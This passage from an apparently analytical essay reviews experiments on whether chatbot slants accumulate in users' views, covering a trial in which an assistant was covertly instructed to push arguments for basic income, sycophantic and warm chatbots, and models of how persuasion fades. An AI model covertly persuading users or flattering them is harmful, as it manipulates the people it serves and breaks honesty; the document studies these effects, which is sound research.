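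The comparison between 0.034 and 0.36 favours the overt conversation in one respect, because people in the overt group answered immediately after the argument, while many in the covert group had seen their last remark days or weeks before. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. This could mean the effect of each remark fades, but people who discuss money or work the day before a survey may differ from other users. The researchers also ran this analysis after seeing the main results.

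### The effect on people who were reached

The 0.034 SD figure is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never encountered the argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided it by the share of people who encountered the argument because of the hidden instruction. That share was 51 percentage points among people who answered the final survey, which gives an effect of about 0.068 SD when calculated from the unrounded figures.

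The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people the argument didn't reach, and that it never made the assistant less likely to argue its side. The second assumption is easy to accept, but the first may be slightly wrong, because some people saw only a hedged mention of UBI and could also have moved a little. If they did, the effect came from more than 51% of the group, and 0.068 is too high for the people who saw a full argument.

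Even so, 0.068 is less than a fifth of the overt effect. If the argument's rarity were the only obstacle, people who received it should have moved about as far as people in the overt group. A passing remark must therefore move people much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

People who saw the assistant argue its side saw it do so in about 2.7 conversations on average, so the total effect of 0.068 SD works out to roughly 0.025 SD per conversation. This is close to the 0.03 SD that Müller and colleagues found for a one-unit difference in the slant of a news article. But the confidence interval for the total effect runs from 0.00 to 0.14 SD, so the effect per conversation could be anywhere from zero to 0.05 SD. If the effect of early remarks had faded by the time of the survey, each remark initially had a larger effect than this average.

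A slant had a larger effect in a pilot on the same service, where people raised the subject themselves. Before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly gave participants one of two assistants and paid them to discuss social media with it. One assistant argued that social media benefits mental health and didn't volunteer any harms, while the other gave both sides. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD during the pilot. Nine weeks after it ended, the difference was 0.03 SD, too small to detect. A parent who asks an assistant whether a son should become a nurse is in a similar position, since the whole conversation is about the subject. But telling an assistant to leave out every harm creates a much stronger slant than leaving out a few male nurses does.

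### Whether more remarks had more effect

If the remarks' effects accumulated, the covert group should have drifted further from the others over time. Velez and colleagues asked everyone one question about UBI each week for seven weeks. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none was statistically significant, and they showed no clear upward trend.

Only a third of the covert group had encountered UBI after five weeks, compared with 60% by the end. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of people reached, it would have been about 0.02 SD at five weeks, less than the margin of error of nearly ±0.04 SD on each weekly estimate. The weekly surveys rule out rapid growth, but they could not have detected growth as small as the final result implies.

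The researchers also compared people by how many openings they were likely to give the assistant to argue about UBI. They ran the hidden instruction on each participant's conversations from the first four weeks and calculated how often it would have produced such an argument. In the covert group, the third of people with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 conversations containing one, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. People with more predicted openings were no more persuaded than those with fewer.

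This is better evidence against accumulation, because the treatment can't have influenced a measure that predates it. But the top and bottom thirds differed in exposure by only about one conversation. At 0.025 SD per conversation, the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD further, or very roughly 0.012 SD for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The estimate was −0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038, which includes both zero and 0.012. People who often talk about money and work may also have firmer views on UBI, which would hide an effect of extra remarks.

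In one comparison, however, people who opposed UBI saw it mentioned in more conversations than supporters did (3.0 against 1.8 on average) and moved further (0.057 SD against 0.022). The supporters weren't harder to persuade, since the overt conversation moved them nearly twice as far as it moved opponents (0.42 SD against 0.22). More exposure would explain the opponents' larger shift, but so would chance, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison.

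### What users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely than those in the control group to say that the service felt biased (0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). So a couple of remarks changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of UBI.

These differences are small and barely statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions they had asked. The overt chatbot raised the rating for "trying to persuade" by 1.55 SD. The covert group also trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasion, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

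Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to persuade users effectively without their noticing through a chatbot's instructions alone, because a company that wanted a larger effect would have to make the chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, and users would notice. That is convincing for remarks about a policy the user hadn't mentioned. It applies less well to the writing assistants, whose users moved half a point and mostly considered the suggestions balanced. Those users had already chosen the subject, so the assistants didn't have to change it to introduce a slant.

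### What the experiment leaves open

The result is strong evidence against the fear that a company could greatly change its users' views on an issue by telling its chatbot to slip in arguments about it. It also shows that a prediction based on a laboratory effect can be far too high. Someone who knew that one conversation moves people by 0.36 SD, and that 60% of users would encounter the subject, might have predicted an average effect of 0.2 SD, which is six times the actual effect.

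Velez and colleagues say even an effect of this size could decide a close election. Naaman, whom Science News interviewed about the writing assistants, says 20,000 people in Pennsylvania can be enough. If the effect on votes is real and is one percentage point, changing 20,000 votes would take two million users.

Velez and colleagues list reasons why covert persuasion might be less effective outside their experiment. They chose an issue on which people are easy to move, paid participants to have conversations and added features that created openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue. Other parts of the design may have reduced the effect. The instruction was deliberately restrained, the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive or feed them biased sources, and participants had known the assistant for only four weeks. The researchers cancelled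 a further survey planned for four weeks after the experiment ended because the effect was so small, so they can't say whether the change in attitudes to UBI lasted.

The experiment's main limitation as a test of the cumulative-exposure model is that the assistant seldom gave slanted answers about UBI. The model depends on users getting such answers often, so the experiment hardly tested whether frequent exposures add up. A slant about nurses and engineers would probably reach users seldom too, because it also depends on a subject coming up. A wider slant would reach them more often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for September 2026 showing that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, which is about 30 a year for someone who has ten conversations a week. They note that outside auditors would also have more answers in which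 to find a general political lean.

A habit of agreeing with the user, or of describing other people's motives unkindly, could appear in nearly every answer. Over the same eight weeks, such a slant would have reached each participant in about 65 conversations instead of 1.2. Suppose its effect were 0.005 SD per conversation, a fifth of the effect of one remark about UBI. If nothing faded, the total would be 0.33 SD, almost as large as the effect of the overt conversation. If half the accumulated effect faded before each new conversation, the total would never exceed 0.01 SD, and a trial of this size would not detect it.

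## Whether one effect lasts until the next

The total effect of a frequent slant on a user depends on how much of each conversation's effect lasts until the next. Several experiments have retested people weeks or months after a persuasive message, and a simple model shows what the results imply for repeated exposure.

### How the total builds and levels off

The ceiling on the total effect, *u*/(1 − *r*), comes from what happens at each exposure. A fraction *r* of the old total (the retention) is left, and the exposure adds one more unit effect, *u*:

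new total = *r* × old total + *u*

The total stops growing when the amount that fades between exposures, (1 − *r*) × total, equals *u*.

Suppose a user reads one slanted answer a week, and each effect has a half-life of one week. Weekly retention is then 0.5, so the total after successive answers is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 times the unit effect, and it approaches a ceiling of 2. If the half-life is instead about 3.6 months, 95.7% of the total remains from one week to the next, and the ceiling is about 23 times the unit effect. The total reaches half of that ceiling after 16 weeks and 90% of it after a year. With a unit effect of 0.01 SD, the two ceilings are 0.02 SD and 0.23 SD.

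The ceiling depends on how many exposures fit into one half-life, so the effect of a slant that people rarely encounter will build up only if it has a long half-life. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of the unit effect.

| Half-life | One exposure a day | One a week | One every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 6.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 week | 10.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3.6 months | 160 | 23 | 6.2 |

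The last column applies to a user who gets 13 answers a year about nurses and engineers, and at that rate an effect with a half-life of a week or less practically doesn't accumulate. If an assistant agrees too readily in every conversation, the exposure of someone who uses it daily is closer to the first column.

The model assumes that every exposure adds the same amount, that effects fade exponentially (by the same proportion in each equal period), and that nothing else counteracts them. Any of these assumptions can fail. A tenth message may add less than the first because the user already knows the point or has grown used to it. An effect may fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, so that no single half-life describes it. The user's other experiences may also counteract the messages, as when a user exposed to the stereotype that nurses are women has a cousin who is a male nurse.

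### Ten months after one conversation

The half-life of 3.6 months comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which had an unusually long follow-up. In its experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated the proposals again 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10).

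Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders, who included world-champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

So about 15% of the AI's effect was left after ten months. If the effect faded exponentially, it halved about 2.8 times in that period, which gives a half-life of roughly 3.6 months. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which corresponds to half-lives of about two to five months and, for weekly exposure, ceilings of 13 to 32 times the unit effect. Some people answered after only five months, which would make the true half-life shorter. The follow-up was not part of the researchers' original plan.

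Effects on donations were less durable. In a separate experiment, talking to an AI led people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

The AI in these conversations was also trying to persuade, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims in each one, which is very different from a mild slant. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether a second or third conversation would add to the effect of the first, but they recommend testing this.

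### Moral judgements after two weeks

If effects had a half-life of 3.6 months, 92% of an effect would remain after two weeks. Two experiments from April 2026 tested people after about that long, and their results differ on how much of the effect remained.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version reasoned from rules that hold whatever the consequences (deontology), and the other from whatever produces the most well-being overall (utilitarianism). Each person exchanged about 49 messages with the chatbot. Afterwards, the group with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations (SD) higher than the other group on deontological thinking and 0.98 SD lower on utilitarian thinking. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD.

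People had therefore kept 59% of one difference and 74% of the other, which implies half-lives of roughly 18 and 33 days. With one such session a week, the cumulative effect would level off at about four to seven times that of a single session. These estimates are rough because only the decline in deontological thinking was statistically significant.

In the other experiment, the effects lasted and may have grown. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated below the midpoint and a more lenient view of acts they had rated above it.

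| Chatbot argued for | People with all three ratings | Before | Just after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter view | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| A more lenient view | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

Neither of the later changes was statistically significant, so the results are better evidence that the effects lasted than that they grew. Lasting effects would still matter a great deal, because with 100% retention the total rises by *u* with every exposure and has no ceiling.

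The result is harder to interpret because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an unusually extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one next time anyway. The scenarios that people discussed with a neutral chatbot don't rule out this explanation, because their ratings started at an average of about 5.5, where upward and downward drifts would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that did rule it out. They also found that the chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts had disappeared after two weeks.

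Participants in both experiments answered questions about the same dilemmas or scenarios each time. Someone who remembers rating an act 7 may repeat the number without still holding that view. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas would have been a stronger test.

### A fast drop and a small remainder

Political advertising shows in more detail how effects fade, because campaigns advertise every day and pollsters interview different people every day. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) matched about 12,000 interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential election with the advertisements that had run in each person's area. An advertisement viewed on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as one viewed in the previous six weeks.

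The researchers estimated that the effect had a half-life of about four days. Exponential decay at that rate would have left less than 0.1% of the effect after six weeks, but they estimated that 5% to 10% remained. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and the House of Representatives, the half-life was one or two days, and they found no lasting effect.

The estimate depends heavily on the type of curve used. For the presidential race, an exponential curve gave a half-life of 11 days and a power curve gave 2 days. Curves that fall steeply and then flatten, as the power curve does, fitted the data slightly better.

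Hill and colleagues explain this shape by two ways of forming an opinion. Most people, they argue, form an opinion when asked for it, from whatever they happen to remember, so a message stops mattering once they forget it. Others judge each message as they hear it and update an overall opinion, which can outlast their memory of the message. The first process resembles Shrum's account of how television viewers estimate crime. If Hill and colleagues are right, the effect of a slant too mild for anyone to think about should mostly fade fast.

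If even a small part of each effect is permanent, the total also has no ceiling. Suppose 15% of each effect is permanent and the other 85% has a half-life of one week. A single effect of 12.9 points would still shrink to 1.9 after ten months, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. With one exposure a week, the fading part of the total would level off at 1.7 times a single effect, while the permanent part would grow by 0.15 times a single effect every week without limit.

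| Weekly exposure for | Total if all of it fades steadily (half-life 3.6 months) | Total if most fades fast and 15% is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 7 | 3 |
| 1 year | 21 | 10 |
| 3 years | 23 | 25 |
| 10 years | 23 | 80 |

The totals are again multiples of the unit effect. Two measurements ten months apart can't distinguish between these columns, although one column's total is more than twice the other's after an eight-week trial and less than a third of the other's after a decade. A permanent remainder is an extreme assumption. If the remainder also fades, the total has a ceiling that depends mainly on how slowly the remainder fades.

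In the presidential race, the lingering effects of earlier advertisements did add up. Hill and colleagues estimate that about half of the advertising effect that remained on Election Day came from advertisements shown in the last week, and the other half came from those shown in the previous five weeks.

They also point out that short-lived effects become long-lived if the messages never stop. If half of each effect remains at the next exposure, the user's total levels off at twice the unit effect and stays there as long as the exposures continue. This would be a continuing harm if the unit effect were large enough, but most of it would disappear within a few weeks of switching to a neutral assistant. Hill and colleagues conclude that votes in lower-level elections can be "rented" but not "bought", meaning that the persuasion is temporary.

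### Whether repeated messages add up

The model predicts that several messages should have more effect than one if they come close enough together. The best evidence comes from *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time* (Lecheler, Keer and colleagues, 2015). The researchers gave 296 Dutch adults news articles that emphasised either the advantages or the disadvantages of spending more on care for the elderly. Some people read one article. Others read four different articles with the same emphasis, one at the start and the others after one day, one week and two weeks. The table shows the difference in opinion, on a seven-point scale, between people who read positive articles and people who read negative ones.

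| | After the first article | Two weeks later | Six weeks after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 0.45 | 0.13 | About 0 |
| Four articles | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.48 |

These figures allow a rough check of the model. The gap for one article fell from 0.45 to 0.13 in two weeks, a half-life of about eight days. With that half-life and a unit effect of 0.50, four articles on that schedule should produce a gap of 1.07 right after the last one, close to the actual 1.12. But the model predicts a gap of only about 0.09 four weeks later, and the actual gap was 0.48. Repetition may have made people forget more slowly, as Lecheler and colleagues expected, or a lasting part of each article's effect may have built up.

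The close match at two weeks could be due to chance, since each gap has a margin of error of about 0.35 points. The growth was also statistically significant only among people who read the negative articles. Nobody went without an article, so the gap measures the difference between two opposite slants, which is presumably larger than the difference between a slanted and a neutral article.

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a larger study on climate change, followed 2,588 people who received either one persuasive message or three, spaced two days or a week apart. Three messages didn't persuade people any more than one did, but the effect lasted longer. A week later, 83% of the effect remained after three messages, compared with 32% after one. After eight weeks this difference had disappeared, and 6–8% of people remained persuaded in both groups.

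Retention of 32% a week means a half-life of about four days, the same as for presidential advertisements. At that rate, the model predicts that three messages will have 1.4 times the effect of one if they are a week apart, and 2.2 times if they are two days apart. The effect did not increase with repetition, which suggests that the second and third messages only restored what people had forgotten. In the model, repetition raised *r* but reduced *u*, and the total never rose much above the effect of a single message.

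Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), in *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, also found no systematic increase in the effect when people read a second article with the same slant. The articles covered the economic consequences of Bulgaria and Romania joining the European Union, and people read the second one 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks after the first. With 1,324 people divided among 24 conditions, about 55 in each, the study could easily have missed a modest increase. People who knew more about politics did show some build-up when the gap between articles was short.

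These experiments used two to four messages, so none can show what happens after a hundred. People may also turn against a message they have heard too often. Lecheler and colleagues cite persuasion research in which agreement began to fall after as few as three repetitions, though they expect readers to tolerate more repetition from news than from advertising. Users might resist a slant even less if they don't notice it.

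### When other messages push back

Lecheler and de Vreese also gave some people two articles with opposite slants. In six of eight comparisons, opinions moved significantly towards the more recent article. Readers who first read about the opportunities in Bulgaria and Romania became more pessimistic after an article about the risks a week later, and those who read about the risks first became more optimistic.

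The model gives a similar result if an opposing message subtracts *u*. When weekly messages alternate in direction, the total right after each one settles at *u*/(1 + *r*), in the direction of that message. Even with a half-life of 3.6 months, this is only about half the unit effect, compared with 23 times the unit effect when every message leans the same way. An assistant's slant is therefore most likely to accumulate on subjects that a user hears little about from anyone else.

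Measured half-lives already reflect some of this resistance. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants spent up to ten months reading news and talking to other people before they answered again, which may have caused some of the fading. Lecheler and de Vreese deliberately chose a subject that was hardly in the news, and only 6% of their participants had seen anything about it between the two surveys. Users hear much more about nurses and engineers, though some of it may reinforce the slant.

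### Why retention is unknown for mild slants

Almost all of this evidence concerns messages that openly argued for something. The closest evidence on an assistant's everyday slant comes from Velez and colleagues' pilot, although the slant it tested was strong. The effect of its one-sided answers about social media fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD in three weeks.

Estimating retention from the size of the initial effect would be risky. Hill and colleagues found that advertisements had about five times as much immediate effect in lower-level races as in the presidential race, but that the effect faded faster. They suggest that people think less about minor races, and so are more easily persuaded but forget sooner. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* raises the opposite possibility, that large effects last and small ones don't.

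Retention is hard to measure directly because most of the effect may be gone by the time researchers test for it. Müller and colleagues found that slanted news articles had an effect of 0.03 SD. If half of that remained a week later, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups to estimate the remaining 0.015 SD to within 0.015 SD. A trial that large would still have only about a 50% chance of distinguishing the effect from zero.

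Testing accumulation with only two exposures is nearly as hard. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to compare the effects of reading one and two articles from partisan news outlets about legalising marijuana. They started with 7,393 people, but no more than 148 read any particular combination of two articles, one in each of two weeks. For Fox News, the confidence interval for the effect of two articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. They calculated that they would need at least 11,000 people to detect the effect of a second article if it added as much as the first, and more if it added less.

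They had more success measuring how long the effect of one exposure lasted, and it varied even between similar messages. People who watched an MSNBC video about breaking up technology companies named an average of 0.49 more companies to break up than people who watched a cookery video. A week later, the difference was 0.23. The effect of two Fox News articles on the same subject had fallen close to zero by the following week.

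If a slant has an effect of 0.03 SD per exposure and people are exposed once a week, the cumulative effect would not exceed 0.06 SD if 50% of it lasts from one week to the next, or 0.7 SD if 95.7% does. Some follow-ups of stronger messages have found retention near 50%, and others near 95.7%.

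## How people's responses change over weeks of use

A trial that follows people for several weeks can measure the total effect of repeated exposure without estimating the unit effect and retention separately. But a single measurement at the end doesn't show how that effect developed over time. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to use a slanted or a neutral assistant, and the two groups differ by 0.20 SD after three weeks. The table shows four ways this difference could have developed.

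| Pattern | After the first session | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears at once and stays level | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Grows | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Wears off | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Appears late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Only an effect that grows over time clearly shows accumulation. An effect that wears off suggests habituation. If an effect appears at once and stays level, the first conversation may have changed people permanently, or each conversation may have a brief effect that the next one renews. A late effect could be a buildup that crosses a threshold, but it could also come from something else that happened around the same time, such as the approaching end of the study.

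### What would show that an effect builds up

Researchers can tell these patterns apart by adding a group that encounters the slant once and then uses the neutral assistant, and seeing whether people who encounter the slant daily end up further from the control group. They can also measure everyone repeatedly and check whether the gap between the slanted and neutral groups widens. A rising score in the slanted group isn't enough by itself, because people may grow more trusting or more bored during a study whichever assistant they use.

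Both checks can mislead. People who encountered a slant once, three weeks ago, differ from daily users in both how often and how recently they encountered it. The gap may also stop widening before researchers first measure it. If people use an assistant every day and each effect has a half-life of one day, the total reaches 97% of its ceiling within five sessions. With a half-life of a week, it reaches 50% after one week and 88% after three. Researchers using weekly surveys can therefore mistake fast accumulation for an immediate effect, though they should detect slow accumulation if it is large enough.

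Participants in the eight-week experiment on basic income answered the same question every week. The results showed no clear growth, but participants saw few slanted answers from the AI. Three other trials avoided that problem by building the treatment into every conversation.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had its own experiences and shows interest in the user's life.

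The researchers controlled the language model's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its internal calculations to push its replies in one direction. They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's usual manner) to 1 (extremely warm). They chose this method over written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a chatbot out of following instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model hardly changed.

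The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to one of five versions of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The version, the topic (personal and emotional matters or government policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations were all assigned at random. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

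The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, average over the month | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with warm ones |
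| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Formed within a week, then stayed level |

The same people, using the same chatbots, therefore showed several of the four patterns at once. A researcher would have concluded that the effect of the chatbot's warmth wears off if they measured only how engaging people found it, but that the effect is immediate and lasting if they measured only whether it seemed like a friend.

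Even the shrinking gap in engagement is only partly due to habituation. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, but ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions.

Kirk and colleagues stress that appeal fell while sadness rose, a pattern psychologists describe as liking something less while wanting it more. Their sadness measure, separation distress, comes closest to showing accumulation because the gap between the warm and cold versions widened, from roughly 5 points to 7 based on their estimates. But this widening was only just statistically significant, and the overall rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People naturally feel sadder about a final goodbye than about a weekend's break, so the rise may not reflect a steadily growing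 attachment.

The topic of conversation had effects that grew more clearly over time. After one week, people who discussed emotional matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance on the chatbot than people who discussed policy, and after four weeks the gap was 10.1 points. The gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points over the same period. Because topics were assigned at random, this is good evidence that some responses to a chatbot build up over weeks. However, it concerns the effect of what people talked about, rather than of a slant in the chatbot's answers.

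### One conversation compared with twenty

Among participants who had a single session, the warm versions had no detectable effect a month later on how likely people thought they were to seek AI companionship in future (1.3 points). After four weeks of daily use, the effect was 5.8 points. Beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious followed a similar pattern, with a difference of 0.9 points after one session and 4.9 after a month of use. Kirk and colleagues conclude that only repeated interactions change what people believe about AI in general.

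That may be right, but the comparison has the timing problem described above. Daily users answered at the end of their last session, whereas people in the single-session study had not talked to the chatbot for a month. One conversation might have had a 5-point effect that faded during that month. To rule this out, the researchers could have asked the same questions right after the single session, or asked the daily users again a month after they stopped.

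A better-timed test measured behaviour. At the end of each study, participants could leave at once or take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that around 28% said goodbye in the single-session study. But participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and someone may feel that a month of conversations calls for a goodbye without being attached to the chatbot.

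Neither liking nor attachment led to better or worse health. The warm versions changed a combined score of depression, anxiety and general well-being by 0.00 SD compared with the cold ones (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude all but small average effects within a month.

### When a milder dose has more effect

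The effects also didn't rise steadily with λ. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5). People found the warmest version less appealing. In an earlier test with 297 people, its replies were rated about as coherent as the others, so people probably dislike a chatbot that shows too much emotion.

The finding matters for the cumulative-exposure model because the dose with the largest effect was close to what ordinary chatbots deliver. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was as warm as their chatbot at a λ of 0.28. A reviewer would probably accept individual replies from a chatbot only slightly warmer than that.

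Researchers often exaggerate a slant to produce an effect large enough to detect, then assume that a milder slant has a smaller effect of the same kind. This trial complicates that strategy because an experiment that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the peak between them.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, tested flattery rather than warmth. The two are related, since Kirk and colleagues found that increasing their chatbot's warmth also made it agree with users more often.

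Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives, and the challenging one raised objections. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, so that agreement could do real harm.

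People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social contacts at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. Users of the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with other people (a difference of 0.03 SD), and the effect on how well they felt other people understood them was too small to detect (0.08 SD).

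Of the three trials' findings, this one comes closest to showing a harm outside the conversation, but it doesn't show that the effect built up over time. The 0.20 SD difference is between the groups over the three weeks, so it could have appeared after the first conversation. The trial had no comparison group that talked to the sycophantic chatbot only once. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, though preregistered, and none of the four main outcomes measured it.

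One of those main outcomes was where people would turn for personal advice. Most still preferred friends and family to their chatbot, but the preference was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) weaker among users of the sycophantic version than among users of the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, which is consistent with an immediate effect that stays level, though it could also be a buildup that finished within a few sessions.

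The researchers' single-conversation experiments make it more plausible that the effect appears early. In one, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD). These effects are about as large as those after three weeks. The questions were different, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that twelve conversations had twelve times the effect of one.

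Only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot clearly grew over the three weeks. It grew with both the sycophantic and the neutral version, but faster with the sycophantic one, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The widening gap between the versions is evidence of accumulation in how people see the chatbot. It is less certain whether this eventually affects their relationships. People were less satisfied with others when the chatbot seemed to understand them nearly as well as other people did, but that is a correlation within the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether any of the effects would grow or level off over months.

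### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a chatbot influences users more when it has information about them. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for relationship advice. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, one had summaries of their earlier conversations, and one had a description based on a long questionnaire they had filled in.

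People reported feeling about 0.15 points closer to the chatbot each day, or 0.6 points closer from the first session to the fifth. They also found it more competent and more useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. These changes occurred whether or not the chatbot had any information about them. On average, people felt only 0.03 points closer to the version with memory than to the one without, and 0.06 points closer to the version with the questionnaire.

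Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drives these changes more than personalisation does. Their trial is better evidence about personalisation than about exposure. It randomly assigned who got a personalised chatbot, but everyone had five sessions, and no comparison group had only one session or talked about relationships with a person instead. The daily rise could therefore come from talking to a chatbot repeatedly, from becoming comfortable with the study, or from who stayed in it. About a tenth of participants dropped out, and the analysis includes only those who finished, even though people whose opinion of the chatbot was falling had more reason to leave.

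Unexpectedly, after the first session, people using either personalised version were less inclined to follow its advice than people using the plain one. The version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions about tailoring replies probably caused the difference. By the fifth session, the gap between the questionnaire version and the plain one had shrunk by about half. A single-session experiment would have found that this kind of personalisation makes people resist advice, but missed that the effect was fading.

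Feeling understood by the chatbot also changed in opposite directions, rising over three weeks in the experiment on flattery but falling over four weeks in the experiment on warmth. The chatbots, topics and schedules all differed, and any of them could explain the difference. The five-day trial doesn't settle the question because it ended at about the point where Kirk and colleagues took their first weekly measurement, and closeness could rise for a week and then fall.

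### From warmth and flattery to stereotypes

None of these trials tested stereotypes, which should build up differently from warmth. Warmth can appear in every reply, while a gender stereotype about nurses or engineers can appear only in the rare answers that mention them. People notice a friendly manner and can tire of it, but they may never notice which pronoun a nurse gets. Since the pronoun isn't why they enjoy an answer, falling enjoyment is weak evidence of whether they are still learning the stereotype.

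Most of the outcomes also concern the chatbot itself, such as how close or understood people feel, whereas stereotypes concern other people. Beliefs about AI consciousness are a closer comparison, because someone who talks to one warm chatbot and comes to think that AI systems in general have feelings has generalised from an example to a whole category, much as a reader might generalise from fictional nurses to real ones. These beliefs changed by about 5 points out of 100 after a month. The same amount of exposure would probably change a stereotype less, because most people have met nurses but few have much independent evidence about AI consciousness.

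The trials' lessons about measurement carry over more safely than their effect sizes. If liking, reliance and a sense of friendship changed differently over time in the same people, there is no reason to assume that stereotypes would change in the same way as any one of them. The trials make it equally implausible that the effects of repeated exposure always build up and that people always get used to it.

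### Feedback between user and chatbot

The researchers set the schedule in these trials, but ordinary users decide how often to come back and what to ask, and an earlier conversation may affect both decisions. In 2007, the communication researcher Michael Slater proposed the reinforcing-spirals model to describe this kind of feedback in media use. In his model, what people watch or read changes their attitudes, which change what they choose next.

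Thomas, Shehata and colleagues (2021), in *How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics*, distinguish three courses that such a process can take:

- In a positive feedback loop, media use and attitudes drive each other upwards. Slater expected this only for limited periods, for example after an event that makes an issue important to someone.
- In maintenance, they keep reinforcing each other, but both stay at a high or low level.
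- In homeostasis, the effects are weak, and a person who is pushed away from their usual level soon returns to it, as a room returns to the temperature set on its thermostat.

We can add feedback to the earlier model of accumulation. Suppose the total effect on a user makes them use the chatbot more, and the extra use adds back a fraction *g* of that total each week:

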